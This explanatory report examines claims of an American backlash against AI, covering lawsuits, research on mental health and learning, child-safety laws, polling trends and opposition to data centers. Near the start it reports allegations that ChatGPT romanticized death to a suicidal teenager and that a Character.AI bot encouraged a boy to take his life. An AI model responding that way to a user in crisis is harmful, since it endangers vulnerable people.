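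Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, that April. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Habib alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. He also alleges that it did not end the conversation or alert anyone when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), he says the conversations led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

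The San Francisco Superior Court is handling both lawsuits in one coordinated proceeding under Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By 1 December the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, and if the court agrees, the product liability claims would fail. The families could still claim negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

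Many of the plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults. Only two of the eight cases in the request for coordination involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawsuits therefore support both the parents' fear that the Journal reported and a wider concern about vulnerable users.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. She says he had used one of its characters compulsively for months and that it encouraged him to take his life, according to The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026), a New York Times story. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury will decide whether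 the chatbot was to blame.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. These claims may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can show that a company misled the public without showing that a chatbot caused a particular death.

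### What research shows about mental health

The JED researchers found that students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributed to these problems or whether students who were already struggling turned to it. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both may happen.

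The other main studies have different limits. The table describes four kinds of evidence, the last three as reported by JCOTS.

| Design | Who or what researchers studied | Finding | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (JED) | 5,500 students | Students who use AI in distress report worse mental health | No |
| Experiment | 3,000 people assigned to different chatbots | Talking to a chatbot that flattered them made later human contact feel more effortful | Yes, but not for serious harm |
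| Chat logs | 19 users who reported severe psychological harm | Chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of the cases in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts | No |
| Simulated teenage health crises | 25 chatbots | General chatbots responded appropriately over 80% of the time, companions 22% | No, because no children took part |

The chat logs show that dangerous replies happen but not how often, because researchers chose users who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. The simulated crises allow a fairer comparison between products, and they show a very large gap between general and companion chatbots. But those tests date from 2025, and companies change their models often.

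There is also some evidence of benefit. Small studies lasting days or weeks found that people felt less lonely, depressed or anxious after using chatbots. In a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. In an earlier Common Sense survey, nearly 40% of teenagers who had used AI companions said they had applied in real life social skills they practiced with AI, though this relies on their own judgment of their skills.

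Researchers can't ethically assign children to a chatbot they expect to be harmful. But they could give some children a version with stronger safeguards and follow both groups for a year or more. Companies would have to cooperate, because they control the products and the usage records.

Parents may have to wait a long time for a firm answer. A 2019 review of more than 80 studies and earlier reviews found only a small negative correlation between digital technology and teenagers' well-being, with many conflicting results. JCOTS concludes that legislators should act on chatbots anyway because the worst harms are serious. This is a strong argument for cheap safeguards, such as a plan for responding to suicidal users, but a weaker one for a complete ban, which would also take away whatever help chatbots give.

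### Whether AI undermines learning

Experiments on learning can show cause and effect more easily, since researchers can give some students AI and then test everyone without it. One of the largest took place at a Turkish high school with nearly 1,000 students. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups practicing math. One had only its usual materials, another had an ordinary chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers.

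Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor version. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Many of them had simply asked it for the answers. The tutor version's hints prevented most of the damage, but students who used it did only about as well on the exam as those who had never had AI, despite their much better practice scores.

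Other AI tutors have improved learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 194 Harvard undergraduates each learned one physics topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and typically in less time. But the instructors had carefully designed the tutor and supplied worked solutions, the experiment covered only two lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

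A World Bank experiment in Nigeria, published in 2025, is closer to ordinary schooling. Secondary school students attended a six-week after-school program where teachers guided their use of a chatbot, mainly to learn English. Their test scores improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short program. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

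Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. On a quiz afterward, developers who had an AI assistant averaged 50%, while those without one averaged 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

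Parents are therefore right to worry about a child who uses a general chatbot to finish homework. The experiments don't support the broader claim that AI in schools always harms learning. They measured results over weeks at most, so they can't show what happens to children who use chatbots throughout their school years.

New York City's public school system blocked ChatGPT on its networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban that May. Parents there later stopped the district from opening its first AI-themed high school, according to an essay carried by the National Education Policy Center. The essay describes a broader, bipartisan revolt against classroom technology, so some of these parents may object to screens in general more than to AI.

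### Company controls and new laws

JCOTS lists controls that the largest chatbot companies have added for minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, restricts conversations with those it identifies as under 18, and lets parents link accounts. Google allows children under 13 to use Gemini only through a parent-controlled account, and Meta says parents can turn off chats with its AI characters. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors in 2025.

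Common Sense, an advocacy group, still rates the companies' chatbots as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards work because companies disclose little about them. Parents also have to manage separate settings for each product. The number of 9-year-olds using chatbots suggests that age limits are weak, though some of those children may have permission through a parent's account.

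In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children. The next month, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.

States have moved faster. Sixteen passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and 10 of the new laws included provisions for minors. A California law that took effect in January requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine.

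Virginia's unsuccessful 2026 bills show how hard it is to write such rules. The House bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots could encourage self-harm or sexually explicit conversations, but its narrow definition might not have covered ChatGPT. The Senate bill could have covered general chatbots and required companies to report deaths and suicide attempts linked to the chatbots within 15 days, but it had no specific rules for minors.

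### Why both parties support restrictions

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and the eighth, Arizona's, is a Democrat. Democratic-leaning California and Maryland have passed laws requiring online services to suit children's needs, as have Republican-leaning Nebraska and South Carolina. Even a White House executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI made an exception for child safety.

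One reason for the agreement is that politicians in both parties already accept that the law should protect children from products that adults may use freely. Another is anger at social media. The Star reported that parents who blame social media for their children's deaths have joined those who blame chatbots. The October lawsuits closely resemble the states' claims against Meta, which settled in August. By March, parents were "crashing congressional hearings and swarming state legislatures," according to a New York Times story quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Parents Pushing for Stronger Limits on Chatbots* (2026).

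These campaigners may not be typical of parents, many of whom don't know that their children use AI. According to WORLD's opinion piece *An addicting, isolating fantasy*, an older Common Sense survey found that only 37% of parents whose teenagers had used generative AI thought their teenagers had used it. Habib said his family never worried about ChatGPT. Parents' concern may therefore grow as they learn more about how their children use chatbots, even if the products become safer. But a parent who wants age checks on ChatGPT may be happy to use it at work, so support for child-safety laws is a poor measure of hostility to AI in general.

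## How fast American opinion turned, according to the polls

The Journal's claim about speed fits data centers much better than AI in general. In one polling firm's surveys, opposition to building a data center locally rose from 26% to 65% in 13 months. Views of AI in general also worsened between 2025 and 2026, by roughly 10 points in several polls, but in a polling trend that goes back to 2021, the only large jump came in 2023. These views seem to have changed little since the report came out.

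### What a poll needs to measure speed

A single poll shows how many people held a view on one date. To measure how fast opinion is changing, a pollster has to ask comparable groups of people the same question at least twice. Survey researchers call a question repeated this way a trend question. If the wording or answer options change, the result can change even when nobody has changed their mind.

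Opinion of AI is also distinct from its salience, or how much the issue matters to voters. Someone can dislike AI and still vote based on grocery prices. The Journal's sources called the speed of change in both opinion and salience unprecedented, or nearly so.

The reporters gave figures for only one opinion poll, Gregory Ferenstein's survey with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. They gave no earlier result to compare it with, so it can't be used to test either claim. To Vima's version of the article also leaves out the survey's sample size, dates and exact question.

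In the survey, 77% of technology founders wanted AI innovation to go as fast as possible, compared with roughly half of Republicans and about 30% of Democrats. The survey is a poor measure of hostility, though. The other 70% of Democrats aren't necessarily against AI, because a person who wanted steady progress could reasonably reject the fastest possible pace.

### How large a change has to be

Two random samples will differ somewhat by chance. The margin of error on the change between them, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

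1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who gave a particular answer in each poll, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. For two polls of 1,000 people with shares near 50%, each fraction is 0.25 divided by 1,000, or 0.00025. The fractions add up to 0.0005, and the square root of that is about 0.0224. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. The margin for a change is larger than the 3.1 points for one such poll because both polls have sampling error.

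Quinnipiac University has asked adults several times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% of 1,562 adults expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults did (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 11-point increase is about three times the 3.6-point margin that the formula gives for this pair, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

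The real margin of error on the change is somewhat wider, because pollsters weight responses to make the sample resemble the population, and weighting makes the results less precise. Quinnipiac's published margin accounts for this in March 2026 but apparently not in April 2025. If weighting affected both polls equally, the margin on the change would be about 4.5 points, and the true increase would probably be between 6.5 and 15.5 points.

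Quinnipiac asked again in September 2026, after the Journal's report, and 53% expected more harm than good from AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two-point fall is too small to be meaningful in polls of this size, but the result does suggest that the previous year's rapid souring of opinion had stopped, at least on this question.

### The trends before and after May 2026

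Few pollsters have asked the same questions about AI for long. Our World in Data (2026) describes two YouGov series as among the few sources that show change over time. They cover workers' fear of automation and whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence. *What does the public think about AI?*, a 2025 review covering the US and Britain, found mixed evidence on how sentiment was changing.

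The table below shows the main national trends. The longest is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports annual surveys with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists the questions Quinnipiac had repeated by March. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) includes a short trend on President Trump's handling of AI. The sample sizes for the first two rows come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

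| Source | Answer | Latest known sample | Before the Journal's report | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 3,488 | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 3,270 | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) | |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 1,397 | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
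| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce job opportunities | 1,397 | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) | |
| YouGov, reported by Axios | Negative view of AI | Not given | 34% (about 2023), just over 50% (May 2026) | |
| Boudreau | Unfavorable view of AI | Not given | 41% (December 2025) | 51% (September) |
| Boudreau | AI is a priority for the president and Congress | Not given | 7% (December 2025) | 16% (September) |
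| UMass Poll | Trump has handled AI poorly | 1,000 | 50% (March 2026) | 57% (September) |

Every pollster found more negative views in 2026 than in its first survey, except Gallup, whose figure was about the same. The pollsters disagree about when the change happened, which matters more for the Journal's claim.

Pew's trend supports the claim least. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". This makes the 2021 result slightly less comparable, but the jump came two years later.

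Gallup found a different pattern. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, about where it had been three years before. If the 2025 sample was about as large as the latest one, the margin of error on that eight-point rise is roughly 2.3 points, so the rise is too large to be sampling error alone.

This helps explain why Quinnipiac's increase looks so steep. Its trend on harm began in April 2025, when Gallup's measure was unusually low, and a rise looks larger when it is measured from a low point. Quinnipiac's older question, on whether workers fear for their own jobs, also dipped in 2025. Pew's measure didn't, so the dip may have been real on some questions and absent on others.

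The answer options also matter. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37% chose in Pew's 2026 poll and 52% in Gallup's. Quinnipiac offered only good or harm. In the year to March, the share who expected more harm rose by 11 points, while the share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share who expected more good fell by four points. In net terms, seven of the 11 points came from people who had not had an opinion, so much of the apparent change of mind was probably people forming an opinion for the first time.

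YouGov's figure rose about 16 points in three years, an average of roughly five points a year. Two readings aren't enough to tell whether most of the increase came early, as it did in Pew's polls, or late.

Some attitudes hardly changed. In January 2026, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that Fox News described as largely consistent since 2023. In Quinnipiac's 2025 survey, 75% of adults said they trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, and 76% said so a year later.

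Poll results since May are mixed but mostly flat. Pew's June result and Quinnipiac's September result are both within the margin of error of their previous ones. Navigator found that opinion had clearly worsened between December and September, but the change may have come before the Journal's May report. YouGov's September article *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern. According to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC) and the University of Chicago also found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year.

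The seven-point increase in the UMass trend is probably real, since it exceeds the 4.4-point margin of error for comparing two samples of 1,000. But the trend reflects views of Trump as well as views of AI, because people who turn against a president tend to rate his handling of most issues lower.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

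This question doesn't track opinion over time, but other pollsters asked similar ones earlier in the year. Fox News found in January that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov put it at 71% in the week before the Journal's report. Because the pollsters worded their questions differently, differences of a few points may not mean much, but these results show no sign of a sharp change during 2026.

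YouGov's next poll, less than two weeks after the report, found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). Axios reported that the shares were 77% and 68% in the earlier poll, which asked a similar question. The wave of coverage in May doesn't appear to have immediately increased either share.

The share who think AI is moving too slowly varies more with how pollsters ask the question. It was 8% in AP-NORC's poll and 6% in Fox's, but 2% in Pew's, where 16% said they were not sure. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that when "not sure" is offered, up to about a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions. Without that option, some people who have never thought about the pace of AI will pick another answer.

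### Five surveys side by side

Roser compared five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He left out polls of people who signed up online to answer surveys, because volunteers can differ from the public in ways that weighting doesn't fix. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, and 3% agreed.

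| Survey | Date in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Gallup | May | More harm than good: 39% | More good than harm: 9% |
| Quinnipiac | March | More harm than good in daily life: 55% | More good than harm in daily life: 34% |
| Annenberg | June to July | Negative effect on the US over ten years: 42% | Positive effect: 17% |
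| Ipsos | October | Extremely bad for society: 17% | Extremely good for society: 2% |

The Annenberg figures are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The Ipsos row shows only the strongest answers, but if milder ones are included, most people in that poll considered AI bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

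Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five, whatever the wording, so there is little doubt that opinion leans negative. The size of the gap is much less certain, since a journalist could correctly report that either 9% or 34% of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm.

The surveys also show dislike of AI in both parties. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap was wider on other questions. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in YouGov's September poll 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious.

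Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the 73% don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. In the same poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

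### The much faster turn against data centers

Opinion on data centers has changed far more than opinion on AI. The longest trend is in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). The firm asked registered voters whether they supported building data centers across the United States, in their local area and on property near their homes.

| Location | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
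|---|---|---|---|
| Across the US | 65% support, 14% oppose | 45% support, 42% oppose | 36% support, 53% oppose |
| Local area | 51% support, 26% oppose | 36% support, 52% oppose | 25–26% support, 65% oppose |
| Near home | 37% support, 40% oppose | 23% support, 64% oppose | 17–18% support, 73–74% oppose |

In Change Research's polls, opposition to a local data center rose 39 points in 13 months, more than three times the 11-month rise in Quinnipiac's measure of pessimism about AI. The last 13 points, from 52% to 65%, took only four months. Based on the firm's published margins, the margin of error on that last increase is about 3.4 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Change Research polls online and does not describe its samples as random, but no plausible error would erase a change this large.

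The early support for data centers was weakly held. In early 2025, few voters had heard much about any plans for data centers near them, and 23% neither supported nor opposed one in their area. Someone who knows only that a data center stores information has little reason to object. Many people then learned about electricity prices and water use, and some saw construction start nearby. Opinion probably moved so fast mainly because people change their minds more easily about a subject they have barely considered.

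Navigator found a similar turn later. Opposition to a local data center rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026, and strong opposition doubled to 36%, Boudreau reported. In Heatmap's August 2026 survey, only 4% of voters said they would strongly support a data center near them, down from 13% a year before, according to TechRadar (2026). Embold Research, which ran Heatmap's survey, is part of Change Research, so the two are not fully independent.

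Republicans also turned against data centers, though they were more favorable at first. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters in Change Research's survey supported a data center in their area. By April, 53% to 55% of Republicans opposed one. In the UMass poll, even Trump's strongest supporters, the most receptive group, opposed a local AI data center by 42% to 25%.

### How wording changes the answers on data centers

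Comparing results from different pollsters can exaggerate how fast opinion changed. In December, Navigator put local opposition at 32%, while Change Research put it at 52%. Comparing Navigator's figure with Change Research's 65% in April would suggest that opposition had doubled in four months, but Change Research's own polls show a rise of 13 points.

Results in 2026 ranged just as widely, from 57% to 75% opposed to a local data center. *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, by the economist Paul Krugman, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll that found 57% opposed and 14% in favor. Navigator found 58% opposed. Quinnipiac in March, UMass in September and University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* all found 65%. A SurveyMonkey poll found 69%, TechRadar reported. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites 70% in a July Fox News poll and 75% in Heatmap's.

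Differences in the questions probably account for these gaps. One is distance. Change Research found opposition about nine points higher when it asked about locations near people's homes rather than in their local area. Another is whether the poll offers a neutral option, which seems to draw more people away from support than from opposition. In Fox's poll, 70% were opposed, 30% were in favor and nobody was undecided. In the UMass poll, about a quarter neither supported nor opposed, 11% supported and 65% opposed.

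Polls for Politico found less opposition to data centers than other polls did. In one, 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In another, published in July, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*. Those figures are low for such a short distance. More than a third of respondents in the first poll took neither side, so many of the people whom other pollsters count as opponents may have no firm view.

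Answers shift further, in either direction, when the question includes more information. Support in the first Politico poll fell from 37% to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Climate Power, an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy, reported in its memo *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* that voters favored data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points. Both results suggest that many people object to particular drawbacks and would accept a data center without them.

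Mentioning AI in a poll question makes little difference to how many people oppose data centers. In April, Change Research told some respondents that data centers power technologies such as AI and told others only that they store and process data. National opposition was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, and the local results hardly differed. In Fox's July poll, opponents mainly cited energy and water, and far fewer cited dislike of AI. People who oppose a data center may still dislike AI, but that doesn't seem to be why most of them oppose it. The rapid shift in opinion on data centers is therefore weak evidence of an equally rapid shift on AI.

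### AI as a political issue

The Journal cites Blue Rose Research's finding that, of the 39 issues it studied, AI gained importance to Americans fastest. Unlike Ferenstein's figures, this finding compares rates of change, but it covers only one year. Some issue rises fastest every year, so showing that AI's rise was unprecedented would require similar figures for earlier years.

In Navigator's polling, the share of Americans who named AI as a priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 for shares near 50%, so the 9-point increase is larger than sampling error would explain. More respondents named inflation and the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (44%), and health care (38%).

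An issue that starts at 7% can double in importance and still be a minor one. AI could also affect votes without showing up in polls that ask people to choose from a list of issues, since a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills might choose the cost of living.

### Whether the speed was unprecedented

To test whether the speed of the shift was "unprecedented", a historian would need polls that repeated the same questions about earlier technologies often enough to show how quickly opinion of each changed at its fastest. The Journal's reporters did not make this comparison.

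Opinion on technology has turned quickly before. American support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In Europe, hostility to genetically modified food grew so fast in the late 1990s that governments stopped approving new crops for several years. These cases don't prove the Journal's pollsters wrong, because a fair test would compare the sizes of the changes over equal periods, but they do show that the claim "unprecedented" needs evidence. Pew's own AI series also shows a larger rise in 2023 than any that Gallup or Quinnipiac measured on questions about harm in the year before the report.

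Support for nuclear power fell after one frightening event, but no single accident explains why voters turned against data centers in 2025 and 2026. A 39-point change without such an event is remarkable, and the claim may well be right for data centers.

The turn against technology companies was slower. In 2015, 71% of Americans thought these companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% thought they had a negative one, according to Pew surveys that Krugman cites. That goodwill was gone by 2022. Krugman also cites a 1999 survey in which people felt very positive about computers and the internet, and argues that today's hostility is not the normal reaction to something new.

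He is probably right that AI has had an unusually cold reception, but that also weakens the idea of a sudden turn. In 2021, twice as many Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. A large majority had approved of technology companies before opinion of them declined, but Pew's surveys never found such a majority for AI. Part of AI's unpopularity may even be left over from that decline, since the same companies sell it.

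### Rising use alongside rising dislike

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened even as they have used it more. Between April and November 2025, the share who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year. Navigator found that 55% used AI at least weekly by September 2026. About one in four adults now uses chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

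Technology executives had expected AI to become more popular as it became more useful, the Journal reported, but these figures don't support that. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reassure people either. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about it, by 12% to 3%, so knowledge may strengthen feelings in both directions.

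People can use AI and still object to its effects. For example, a person can find a chatbot helpful for writing emails and still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as 70% of adults did in Quinnipiac's survey. Krugman adds that some use isn't voluntary, because employers push workers to adopt AI and Google has put it into search without a way to opt out. Polls that measure only how often people use AI can't distinguish critical or reluctant users from enthusiasts.

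### How Americans compare with other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic people in the world about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans rated AI's present effect on society as negative and 10% as positive, while most saw a mixture. Worldwide, the share of people who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford data that Axios cited. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't comparable, but global opinion was improving shortly before American opinion worsened.

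People in other rich countries share some of Americans' worry about AI. According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". AI use may not be the cause. People in rich countries may have more to lose if AI disrupts office work, and people in poorer ones may hope it will bring them services they lack. Pollsters would have to repeat one question in several countries over the same months to find out whether American opinion turned unusually fast.

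## How other news outlets retold the report

At least seven other outlets and websites excerpted, summarized or borrowed from the Journal's report. The fullest summaries dropped most of its qualifications, and Entrepreneur's headline presented the $156 billion value of stalled projects as a loss. These retellings add very little evidence. The Associated Press, the New York Times and Agence France-Presse did their own interviews, so their articles better support the claim that a backlash exists. Some commentators think alarming coverage or a Chinese campaign created the backlash, but their evidence is weak.

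### Reporting before 19 May

Reporters had covered local anger about data centers for months. The Associated Press published *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) in January. Its photograph, which Levy took in December, shows residents of Spring City, Pennsylvania, at a meeting about a data center proposed for the grounds of a former state hospital. Time's *The People VS. AI* followed in March.

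The New York Times story from late April, which the Miami Herald carried, is based on interviews with people in Texas, Idaho and Indiana. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. The lawsuit gives the newspaper a stake in the subject, but doesn't by itself discredit the interviews.

Axios published its account two days before the Journal and added from its own reporting that executives at several leading AI labs had been surprised to hear that people disliked AI. Rahul Vohra, whose company makes an AI email assistant, answered a question about poor polling with "We don't really see that."

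### What the summaries changed

Political Wire changed the report the least. At 10 a.m. on 19 May, it posted two paragraphs of it word for word, including the phrase "isolated acts of violence".

Three other outlets paraphrased the report: Entrepreneur in *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, Raw Story in *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*, and Newser in a 24 May summary preserved in Financial Radars' *Americans Are Pushing Back at Latest 'Political Villain'* (2026). The table compares their versions with the Journal's text as it appeared in To Vima.

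| The Journal | Entrepreneur | Raw Story | Newser, in Financial Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion soured at a speed "all but unprecedented" | "Unprecedented" | "Unprecedented" | "So fast that even tech royalty is getting booed" |
| Opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth some $156 billion | Headline: it "cost the industry $156 billion"; text correct | Correct, but no tracker named | Dozens of data centers "delayed or scrapped" |
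| Heatmap counted a record 20 cancellations in early 2026 | "20 more", Heatmap not named | Correct, but no tracker named | Left out |
| The violence was "isolated" | Left out, and each attack became several | "Increasingly alarming" | Left out |
| AI still trailed the economy, immigration and foreign policy | Left out | "A dominant political issue" | Left out |
| Permit problems and equipment shortages also obstructed projects | Left out | Left out | Left out |

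The $156 billion is the announced value of the 48 projects, some of which were only delayed, so it isn't money the industry lost. Entrepreneur described the figure correctly in the article, but anyone who read only the headline would have got a false number.

Entrepreneur's "20 more" is also misleading because it combines Data Center Watch's 48 projects with Heatmap's 20, although the two trackers count different outcomes. Neither tracker published the combined total of 68.

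Nobody in the Journal's report describes panic, though the reporters called the situation an acute crisis for the industry, and executives wondered how to win people over. Raw Story made a worse error when it claimed that AI had become "a dominant political issue," which contradicts the ranking of issues in the Journal's report. Raw Story also gave a December total of about 90,000 Facebook members, apparently by dividing the Journal's 360,000 by four instead of using the researchers' count.

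Newser wrote that polls showed support for rapid AI development "has plunged". The Journal's only figures on this come from a single date, in Gregory Ferenstein's poll, so they can't show a fall. The Journal may have encouraged the mistake, since its subheading mentioned "plummeting poll numbers". Newser also changed parents' worry about education into worry about "classroom cheating", and a Detroit muralist's fear for future work into a complaint by activists "rallying" against data centers.

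All three summaries omitted the permit problems and equipment shortages, which made local opposition look like the only obstacle the developers faced. Nearly every omission in the summaries made the backlash look bigger.

### Other versions of the article

The Journal also changed its own text. *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth* (JL, 2026), a blog post from 22 May, reproduces a later version. That version adds that Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, had proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in South Carolina. It also describes Sid Miller as calling for a "ban" in Texas, where To Vima's text uses "moratorium". Some differences between the retellings and To Vima's text may therefore come from the Journal's edits. But both versions contain every qualification in the table, so the edits don't explain why the summaries left them out.

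JL wrote in an introduction that the Journal "reports" that Americans hate AI. The Journal's reporters were quoting Dylan Patel, who said this on a podcast.

Michael Chugani's column in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, took little from the Journal besides the word "rebellion". Its evidence came from other sources, including a Stanford comparison of 30 countries that Chugani found in the New York Times. In that comparison, Americans had the least faith in their political leaders' ability to regulate AI.

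### Why ten articles can be one piece of evidence

Suppose a reporter who checks a detail gets it wrong one time in ten. If two reporters check it independently, both will be wrong only about one time in a hundred, so their agreement is strong evidence. If one reporter checks it and nine other writers copy the result, all ten articles will still be wrong one time in ten. The nine copies show that the story interested editors, but they don't make the detail more likely to be true.

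In its account of the Festus election, the Journal wrongly counted Brian Wehner among the council members who approved the March agreement, and Raw Story and Newser repeated the mistake. A reader who found the claim in all three places might reasonably have thought it was well confirmed.

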